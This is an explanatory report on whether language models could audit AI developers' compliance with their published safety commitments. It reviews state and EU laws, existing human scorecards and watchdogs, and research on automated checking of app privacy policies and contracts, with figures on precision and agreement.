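# Can language models audit whether AI developers honour their published safety commitments?

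## What have AI developers promised, and what does auditing a promise involve?

A safety commitment is a published statement by an AI developer that it will or won't do something related to safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other companies that build the most capable AI models have made such statements since 2023, some to governments and some on their own websites. At first no AI law required the companies to keep them. Since January 2026 a California statute has required the largest developers to follow the safety documents they publish, so whether a company kept a commitment is now partly a legal question. Checking is slow because someone has to find the commitment, work out what it requires, and search technical documents and announcements for signs that the company complied. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read that much text in minutes. The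 reliability of their answers depends first on what the companies promised.

### The kinds of commitment

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The companies said they would attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, but in September the White House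 changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. An auditor has to decide which wording applies before looking at any evidence.

The next large round of promises came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The major US developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks with tiered risk thresholds, each tied to specific safeguards, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Keeping the Seoul promise therefore largely means writing more detailed commitments and following them.

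A safety framework is a document in which a developer names dangerous capabilities or risk levels and the safeguards it will apply at each. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google a Frontier Safety Framework. The framework xAI published in August 2025 includes an unusually precise rule that the company will not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which leaves "material" largely open to interpretation. Developers also revise these documents, so an audit has to use the version in force on the day in question. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company could not meet its safety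 thresholds.

Companies publish a system card (some call it a model card) when they release a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 includes tests of whether the model respects the order of priority among instructions from different parties. A system card is mostly a report rather than a promise, but it is usually the first place to look for evidence that the company did the testing its framework describes.

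The last kind is the model spec, a developer's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. One of its rules is that models should never generate sexual content involving minors. Under Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's Constitution, Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. When the governance researcher Chan surveyed the field in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, only these two developers had published specs. A spec is an unusual commitment because it concerns the behaviour of a product that the company can shape by training but cannot fully guarantee. Checking whether a model follows its spec requires observed practice (what outsiders see the developer or its model do) as well as documents.

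### How pledges gained legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but developers decide its content. For example, they must describe how they set thresholds, but the statute does not specify what those thresholds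 should be.

Several of the statute's other duties look easier to check. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, and a system card counts as one. The report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its own compliance, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty.

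The law allows some of the evidence to stay private. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redaction. Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims.

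New York has copied most of this. Its governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's framework duty almost word for word. One difference that may matter to an auditor is that New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's asks only how the developer approaches it.

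Illinois went further with an act that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Under the engrossed bill, a late draft set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework duty and the audits both start in January 2028. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The same draft calls for developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This small provision would probably be most useful to people who audit with software.

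California does not yet require developers to undergo audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that, of two newer state laws, one creates a voluntary tier of accredited verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors. Recommendations that the state released on 18 November 2026 would change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes mandatory independent verification and baseline standards set by the state and no longer by the companies. The legislature has not enacted these proposals.

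The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a framework and reviews it at least yearly. The review covers whether the company adhered to the framework and, if not, why. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, receives the complete, unredacted framework within five business days, while the public can expect summaries at most. Signatories must also send the Office their model specs, as Chan points out. The European arrangement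 therefore produces better evidence than the American ones, but outsiders see less of it.

### What an audit consists of

An audit compares evidence with a criterion and produces a verdict. In American financial auditing, the criterion is a set of accounting standards written by an independent board, which a federal regulator oversees. With a safety framework, the company under audit writes the criterion itself, often without an auditor in mind.

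The first job is to break the prose into obligations. An obligation is the smallest part of a commitment that someone can check alone: who must do what, when, and what would show it. Each has a trigger, the event that makes it apply. The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 can serve as an example. As Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe it in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The trigger is a new model. There are four obligations, one for each kind of risk. A check is one obligation applied to one company or one release, so three releases make twelve checks. (The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about how those checks come out.)

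A check can end in one of four verdicts. "Kept" means the evidence shows that the company did what the obligation requires. "Broken" means the evidence shows that the trigger occurred and the company did not act. "No public evidence" means the obligation applied but the public record does not settle what happened. "Undecidable from the wording" means careful readers could disagree about how the words apply to the same facts, even with full access to the company.

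Which verdict applies can depend on a single verb in the promise. Suppose a system card gives no tier for loss of control. If the developer promised to publish the tier with the model, and it appears nowhere else, the promise is broken. If the developer promised only to assign a tier, its staff may have done so privately, and the right verdict is "no public evidence". SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a published summary of the assessments, but a missing summary would breach the statute without proving that the company skipped the assessment.

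Wang and colleagues scored each White House signatory one or zero on 30 indicators. A zero meant that their search had not found adequate documentation from the company, and they acknowledge that a company could have met its commitment without publishing anything about it. They also found the White House text too imprecise to settle whether a company had done what it promised. It is unclear, for instance, whether hiring three people would count as "empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase from one of the commitments. When their scorers disagreed, the researchers wrote more specific criteria. This makes a check decidable, but the auditor then judges the company against a reading of the promise that the company never agreed to.

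Timing causes a similar problem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code says that the AI Office will not necessarily consider signatories in breach of their commitments if they do not implement all of them immediately after signing. An auditor who relied only on the Code's text could therefore report breaches that the AI Office does not recognise.

People who argue about AI companies' promises often confuse whether a company published what it said it would with whether it did what it said it would. An auditor can often check the first using a dated web page. For the second, Chan distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from testing a model or reading about its tests and failures, from process evidence, which concerns what the developer's staff did. Outsiders can gather some behavioural evidence themselves, but they mostly depend on the company's own account for process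 evidence.

An audit cannot show whether a promise was worth making, because it only checks the developer's conduct against that promise. Gallagher argues that auditing achieves little if the standards are hollow, since a company can write rules that it is sure to pass. Gallagher also reports the view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescription as a strength because he thinks the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. One can accept Ball's point about legislators and still think that someone other than the developer should judge whether its rules are adequate. Without that separate judgement, readers cannot infer from a verdict of "kept" how safe a model is.

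### What a language model would do, and how to measure its errors

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation, one word or fragment at a time. On its own it can draw only on its training data, which would not include a system card released last week. Retrieval gives it other documents to draw on. Software splits a collection into passages, ranks them by how closely they match a question, and adds the best matches to the model's input along with the question. The ranking compares either shared words or lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning. In more recent systems the model also writes its own search queries, opens pages and searches again. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with such a tool. For each company and indicator, a script queried Perplexity, a search service built on language models, for company actions that might fit, and the researchers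 then reviewed the linked pages themselves. A failed search looks the same as a company having published nothing, so an auditor could mistake one for the other.

A model acts as a judge when its input contains a criterion, some evidence, a list of permitted verdicts and an instruction to choose one. The model usually must also give a reason and a supporting quotation, so that a person can check the result. It generates the verdict like any other text, and the verdict can be wrong even if the reason is fluent.

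Researchers check how often such verdicts are right by comparing them with those of human experts. In an invented example, an expert and an auditor model (a language model that finds evidence or gives verdicts) each rate the same 100 checks as broken, partly kept or kept. The expert's ratings count as correct.

| Expert's rating | Model: broken | Model: partly kept | Model: kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
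| Broken | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Partly kept | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Kept | 1 | 5 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 68 | 100 |

Precision is the share of reported breaches that are real. The model reported 12 breaches and the expert confirmed 8, so precision is 67%. Recall is the share of real breaches that the model reported. It reported 8 out of 10, so recall is 80%. Precision depends heavily on how common breaches are. If only one check in 100 involved a real breach, and the model had the same recall and raised false alarms at the same rate, its precision would drop to about 15%.

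The two raters agree on 86 of the 100 checks, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that answered "kept" every time would agree on 70. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It needs ordered ratings, so the example uses a graded scale instead of the four verdicts. With a common choice of weights, a one-step disagreement counts as 1 point and a two-step disagreement as 4. The table has 12 one-step and 2 two-step disagreements, which add up to 20 points. If the raters had given out the same number of each rating at random, they would have averaged 92.8 points. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 20/92.8, or about 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which is also the score of the model that always answers "kept".

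## How do people check these promises today?

Researchers need verdicts from human experts to measure a model's errors, and few exist on whether AI developers have kept their promises. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt when they scored the companies that made commitments to the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade developers twice a year. The Midas Project records changed policies and possible breaches on a dashboard called Watchtower. People make the judgments in all three cases, but only Wang and colleagues went through a whole set of promises one at a time.

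### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the eight commitments and adapted their method from an earlier scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores.

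The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They first collected blog posts, model cards, research papers, safety frameworks and similar documents for each company. They then ran the Perplexity searches, having found Perplexity better at turning up new documents than search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People did all the scoring. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and backed every score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four researchers discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score.

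Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it looks weaker after a correction for chance. Just over half of the final scores were ones, and two people assigning ones at random at that rate would agree about half the time. On that assumption, kappa is about 0.51. (Weighting makes no difference when only two scores are possible.) The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. As a rough standard, an auditor model that agreed with one of these scorers three times out of four would be doing as well as the other scorer did.

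The companies scored 53% on average, or 52% according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which scored between 73% and 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Every company had reported what its models can do, which the market rewards anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

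Protection of model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The average is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give the software company Palantir zero for weight security in the text of their paper but full marks in their table. Full marks would raise the average to 23%, which would still be the lowest of the eight.

Watermarking and related ways to identify AI-generated content had the highest average score, at 92%. Many companies earned these points without doing anything, because they make no audio or image models. The commitment didn't apply to them, so an auditor would do better to leave them out of the average. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%.

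### What a missing document means

Scores depend heavily on the rule that missing documentation counts as zero. There is a good case for this rule, because the company holds the evidence and can usually publish some of it with little downside. At least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without endangering their models. The rule also saves scorers from guessing what happens inside a company, and any company can raise its score by publishing documentation.

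Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and companies may not be allowed to release what they have shared with governments or each other. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them.

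The rule seems right for measuring how well companies document what they have done, which is how Wang and colleagues present their scores. It would be wrong for an audit, which should record most of these zeros as "no public evidence". Training or testing an auditor model on the scores, with each zero treated as a breach, would reward it for reporting a breach whenever it found no evidence.

The study was also poorly suited to finding breaches. The researchers asked Perplexity what a company had done that "might fit" an indicator, but didn't ask for contrary evidence. When a company's conduct was mixed, the scorers gave credit for the helpful part. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though it also encrypts messages in a way that hides child sexual exploitation from detection.

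The scorers were stricter about what companies claimed for themselves. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covers its AI systems. Meta argued that publishing details of its models' capabilities and limitations met the commitment to share information. The researchers disagreed, because they read that commitment as requiring more than public disclosure.

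### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from Europe. The institute released this fourth edition in July 2026 and still listed it as current on its home page in early December.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Like Wang and colleagues, they used the companies' documents, but they also used news reports and the results of outside safety tests. On 20 April they sent each company a survey of 35 questions, many about matters companies seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

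Seven outside experts then read the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, the area with the lowest grades, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

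The experts judged companies against an absolute standard, so most of these grades don't show whether a company kept its promises. A company could keep all of them and still fail because it had promised too little. A few indicators concern commitments, including the Seoul pledges, but companies got credit on others for things that none of them had promised to do, such as answering the institute's own survey. The staff also listed the relevant parts of the EU Code and the new state laws beside the evidence as background, but the experts did not have to grade against them.

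The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer said OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers had a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose policy now makes even considering a pause depend on its competitors. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, explaining that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result.

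An audit against only the version in force would miss all of this, because a company that withdraws a promise before it is triggered has not broken it. The auditor would also have to compare versions and report any weakening separately from the verdicts.

In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios quotes a reply from only one of the nine companies, Mistral, which objected that the Index penalises developers who release their models' weights, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need. Axios also points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. That makes it more important to know how far the experts agreed, though it is not a reason to dismiss the grades. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential.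 It also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

### Watching for changes and breaches

The Midas Project's staff use Watchtower to record changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, according to Gallagher. In March 2025 the group reported that Anthropic had deleted its White House commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour them. Comparing the two versions of the website revealed the deletion, but the company had to clarify whether it still stood by the commitments.

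An alleged violation takes more work, because someone has to start from an event, usually a model release, find the rule it triggers, and search the system card and announcements for the step the rule requires. Sometimes the staff also question the company. After Google updated a Gemini model in February 2026, for instance, they asked a spokesperson whether the company had published new risk evaluations, then followed up on the answer.

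Checking these promises can be quick. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by 10 February Fortune (2026) had reported both the Midas Project's allegation about the release and OpenAI's reply.

The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog. When it launched in 2024, it announced that it would use public advocacy to push companies towards better self-governance. Its first major campaign called on Cognition, a startup that makes coding agents, to publish a safety policy. The group says on its website that when it finds a company backtracking, it mobilises employees, customers and allied groups until the company changes course. It relies on public donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. It refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, which removes one obvious conflict of interest.

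A campaigner has more reason to look for broken promises than for kept ones. The allegations can still be correct, and readers can check many of them against the companies' own documents. But nobody can use Watchtower to calculate how often companies keep their word, because it does not list the checks they passed. The group's earlier study of the Seoul pledges was more balanced, since it graded the signatories whether or not they had done well. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises*.

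### How the methods compare

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Watchtower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16 companies, one set of eight commitments | 9 companies, 37 indicators, mostly about practices | Major AI companies, policy changes and alleged violations |
| Update speed | One study, published about ten months after its evidence ended | Twice a year, about a month after the evidence ends | As events happen, sometimes within days |
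| Labour | Four researchers, 960 initial scores | Staff, a company survey and seven experts | Staff of a nonprofit that relies on donations |
| Agreement between scorers | 75.6% before discussion | Unknown, as individual grades are confidential | Unknown |
| Company's right to reply | Not part of the method | Survey before grading | Questions in some cases, and replies through the press |

None of these methods is both thorough and fast. By the time Wang and colleagues published their scores in October 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, so the scores described an older flagship model. The workload helps explain the delay. If each initial score took 15 minutes (a guess, and probably a low one, since each needed a source and a quotation), 960 of them would take one person six working weeks. That estimate covers one document at one date, and excludes the initial collection of evidence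 and the discussion of 117 disagreements.

Trackers that depend on one or two people can also stop. Stein-Perlman (2024) launched a scorecard of AI developers in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describing it as unfunded and entirely his own work. By July 2026 the scorecard had not been updated for ten months, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still used it for the Index. Meanwhile, demand for people who can do this work is rising. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

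The method that covers the most promises gives companies the fewest chances to reply, but asking them seems worthwhile. Wang and colleagues note that when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments in 2024 how they had addressed each one, six answered. A company's answer can point to a document that the auditor missed, but without proof it can't settle whether the company kept its promise.

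### Which parts of the work are repetitive

Much of the work is clerical. Someone has to find each company's documents, record their dates, save copies so that later changes can be spotted, match passages to indicators and copy the quotations. Software could do most of this, and a person could check a quotation by opening the source. Software could also catch slips like the two scores for Palantir, or the Index's two grades for OpenAI, which gets a C+ in one line of the full report but a C in the tables there and in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

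Deciding what a promise's wording requires takes judgement. Wang and colleagues counted a trust and safety team as empowered if the company identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Another reader could reasonably choose a different test, and anyone applying this one has to decide what "adequate" means. An auditor also needs judgement to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, or how to treat a company when some of its actions fit a promise and others conflict with it.

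Searching takes more judgment than it seems to, because someone has to decide when they have searched enough to conclude that there is no public evidence. Scoring becomes more routine once people have written specific criteria, and a language model could plausibly do a first round of it. Human attention would then be most useful on checks like the 117 on which the two scorers disagreed, where the wording or the evidence supports more than one answer.

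## What has automated checking of privacy policies and contracts shown?

Software already does part of the work of checking whether companies follow their privacy policies, which state what personal data they collect and whom they share it with. These policies are the closest precedent for safety commitments because outsiders can run a company's app, record what it sends, and compare that with the policy. Researchers first did this with hand-built language software and now often use language models. Work on contracts has mostly examined only the text, but it has tested whether software can find the relevant passage and decide what it implies, as an auditor model must.

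### Turning a policy into claims

An automated check starts by breaking the policy into small claims. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that reduces each relevant sentence to four parts: who acts, what they do, which data they handle, and who receives it. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). The program also learns how terms are related, such as that an email address is a kind of personal information, from phrases like "demographic information, such as your age and gender" in a large set of policies. It can then flag a policy in which a company says it collects no personal information and later says it collects email addresses.

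The four parts do not include the purpose of the data use. A company that promises not to use location data for advertising may still collect it for maps, so PolicyLint ignores negative statements with the verb "use". *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested a later tool that does extract purposes and found that it got 55% of them right, compared with more than 84% for the other parts of a claim.

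PolicyLint reported contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 policies for popular Android apps. Andow and colleagues read 510 of these contradictions and judged 496 to be real, a precision of 97.3%. One student author usually made each judgement alone, and the researchers did not measure recall. Many of the contradictions came from carelessness. For example, 59 of the policies they read used one of three templates.

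The researchers also emailed the companies, and 11 of the 244 that received the email replied. Three corrected their policies, and four said that the researchers had read an old version. Another argued that an email address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as the user's name. An auditor of AI developers should expect similar replies about superseded frameworks and the meaning of words like "material".

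### Recording what an app sends

The other half of the comparison is a record of the app's behaviour. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) took this record from AppCensus, a system that runs each app on a modified version of Android and operates it automatically. AppCensus logs when the app reads sensitive data, such as the phone's location or serial number, and intercepts the app's internet traffic. When sensitive data appears in the traffic, AppCensus records the type of data and the address that received it. The researchers' own program, PoliCheck, then identifies the company that owns the address and looks for claims in the policy that cover that data and recipient.

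The game Furby BOOM! broke a promise in its privacy policy. The policy stated that the company's apps did not send the device ID to any third party, but AppCensus recorded the game sending the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the device, to Unity, the company behind its game engine.

PoliCheck compared 45,603 of these data flows, from 13,796 apps, with the apps' policies and gave each flow one of five labels. The researchers then checked a sample by hand.

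| Label | What the policy contains | Share of flows | Correct in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact data and recipient | 0.5% | 86 of 90 (clear and vague together) |
| Vague | Only broader terms, such as "third parties" | 56% | Included above |
| Omitted | Nothing that covers the flow | 32% | 18 of 25 |
| Incorrect | A statement that the flow does not happen | 4% | 35 of 38 |
| Ambiguous | Statements that conflict with each other | 8% | Not checked |

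Andow and colleagues report that up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. Omissions account for most of that figure, and PoliCheck was least reliable on them. Seven of the 25 omissions in the hand check were false alarms, mainly because the company had spread its disclosure over several sentences or sections. The researchers also set aside 27 flows as too uncertain to judge. They describe doing this only for omissions, so the 27 were probably suspected omissions too. If so, the researchers confirmed only 18 of 52 suspected omissions.

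PoliCheck did much better when a policy explicitly denied something the app had visibly done. It found incorrect disclosures in 719 apps, or 5.2%, and was right about 92% of those checked by hand. The difference matters for safety commitments because a verdict of "no public evidence" also depends on showing that something is missing from a long and untidy set of documents.

Some suspected omissions depended on how the policy's wording was interpreted. The policy for the game Ant Smasher mentioned "other sorts of information arising from your device", which might or might not cover the location data and identifiers that the game shared with advertisers. Andow and colleagues thought a legal expert would have to decide.

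They also showed that a tool can miss violations if it ignores which parties an obligation covers. Earlier tools checked whether a policy mentioned a type of data, but not who received it. A company could therefore pass by saying it collected device identifiers itself, even if its app also sent them to advertisers. The researchers estimated that such tools would have wrongly approved at least one data flow in up to 38.4% of the apps.

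### Checking a million apps

In *MAPS*, Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) searched the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps for commands that read sensitive data, rather than running the apps, which takes a lot of computing power. To interpret the privacy policies, they trained software on 350 policies that legal experts had labelled by hand. Almost half of the apps (49.1%) had no link to a privacy policy. The median app had three potential problems, meaning practices in its code that no policy disclosed.

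In a hand check of 100 apps, the precision of MAPS varied widely with the type of data. It was 96% for undisclosed access to device identifiers by third parties, but only 29% for undisclosed access to phone numbers. Of the apps that the researchers could assess, 58 of 79 had the first problem and 3 of 83 had the second. The rarity of the second problem probably explains part of the gap, because precision falls when real cases are scarce.

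MAPS worked well for choosing which apps to investigate. In a pilot with staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, Zimmeck and colleagues narrowed the search to nine popular children's apps, in which MAPS reported 60 practices. A manual check confirmed 47, rejected 10 and was inconclusive on 3. Someone would still have to run the apps to find out whether the confirmed cases breached children's privacy law, because a breach requires data to leave the phone and MAPS detects only that an app reads it.

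Outsiders have also tested a promise about security. *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019) identified 9,424 apps that sent personal identifiers without TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic. The companies behind 28.4% of these apps claimed in their privacy policies that they took measures to secure data transfer.

### What language models have added

Aryal and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same tasks as several older tools, using the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT. Each model received either a short instruction or a detailed one with definitions. The best combination of model and instruction achieved an F1 score of 94% at checking whether a policy contained the disclosures required by Article 13 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An older tool built for the purpose scored 48%. (F1 combines precision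 and recall, and is low if either is low.) On a more detailed test that also covered Article 14, the best combination scored 89.9% and another older tool scored 68.7%.

The same models were poor at finding contradictions. They flagged 120 across the ten policies, and the researchers accepted 18. Precision ranged from 9.1% for GPT-5.2 with the short instruction to 26.3% for the same model with a definition of a contradiction. One false alarm was that WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the provider for European users but directs enquiries to an American one. The researchers counted borderline cases as errors, so a more lenient reader would have accepted more, but probably not enough to make the output usable without review.

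PolicyLint did even worse on these policies. It reported five contradictions, all in the retailer Shein's policy and all false. Its 97.3% precision in 2019 was measured on selected categories of contradiction in a much larger and older collection, and evidently did not hold for these ten documents. An auditor model that performs well on last year's system cards would need to be tested again on this year's.

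The gap between the two tasks is probably because a GDPR check involves looking for a known item in the document, such as the company's identity, while finding contradictions means comparing every pair of statements, most of which are harmless, and deciding which tensions matter. Starting an audit from one obligation and looking for specific evidence is more like the GDPR check, whereas asking a model to read a developer's documents and report anything suspicious is more like the search for contradictions.

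Using several models may catch more contradictions, since 15 of the 18 real ones turned up under only one combination of model and instruction. It is less clear that a vote among models improves accuracy. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) used a panel of three language models to look for policies in which a reassuring commitment conflicts with a practice described elsewhere, such as a promise not to sell data alongside an account of sharing it with advertising partners. By majority vote, the panel confirmed at least one such conflict in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026 (12.2%) and 42 of 115 from 2015 (36.5%).

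A second run with different models gave 13.0% for the 2026 policies, suggesting the result is fairly stable. But the figure rose to 20.3% when Brackin removed a filter that excluded pairs of statements with dissimilar wording. No human expert has checked the panel's verdicts, so their precision is unknown. Few contradictions were confirmed on review in the test by Aryal and colleagues, so agreement among models is weak evidence that the contradictions Brackin reports are real.

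Other recent studies compare policies with information outside the text, though not always with what apps do. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) used a language model to compare the policies of about 10,000 apps with the data safety labels that developers fill in on Google's app store. This can expose inconsistencies, but both statements come from the developer and both could be wrong. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) comes closer to checking behaviour. It runs on the user's phone and compares the permissions an app holds with the data practices its developer declared, although a permission shows only what the app could read.

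*GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) provides a test set of 1,951 real GDPR violations in source code. No method was best at every task. Agents, which work in several steps and can use tools, were best at judging whole files, but a language model on its own was better at finding the line that contained the violation. Retrieval had the highest precision at sorting code into several kinds of violation at once.

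Fixed rules are still useful in such systems. *Hybrid Privacy Policy-Code Consistency Check using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model only for the first reading of the text and relied on rules to compare policy with code. In a preliminary test, this raised precision by 37.6% and cut the amount of text the model processed by 93.5%. Aryal and colleagues used an older tool, built around a graph of linked claims and described in *PoliGraph* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2022), to tally data practices across their ten policies. It was more precise than the best language model, with 98.2% of its entries correct against 93.4%, but it missed far more practices.

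This suggests that an audit could use a language model to extract dates, triggers and required actions, and ordinary software to make the simple comparisons. For example, once someone has established the two dates, software can reliably check whether a company published a report before it released a model.

### Finding clauses and deciding what they imply

Contract review involves finding the relevant passages and then judging what they mean. CUAD, a test set that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in 2021, measures how well models do the first task. It contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students and lawyers marked 41 kinds of clause, such as caps on liability. The best model at the time could find 80% of the clauses, but only 44% of the passages it flagged were correct. When the researchers set it to find 90% of the clauses, only about 18% of the flagged passages were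 correct.

Those figures come from models much weaker than today's. The GDPR test by Aryal and colleagues is similar in that it also involves checking whether a document contains provisions of a given kind, and its F1 score of 94% suggests large progress. The trade-off still matters, though, because an auditor who wants to report that no evidence exists needs very high recall and may have to read many irrelevant passages to get it.

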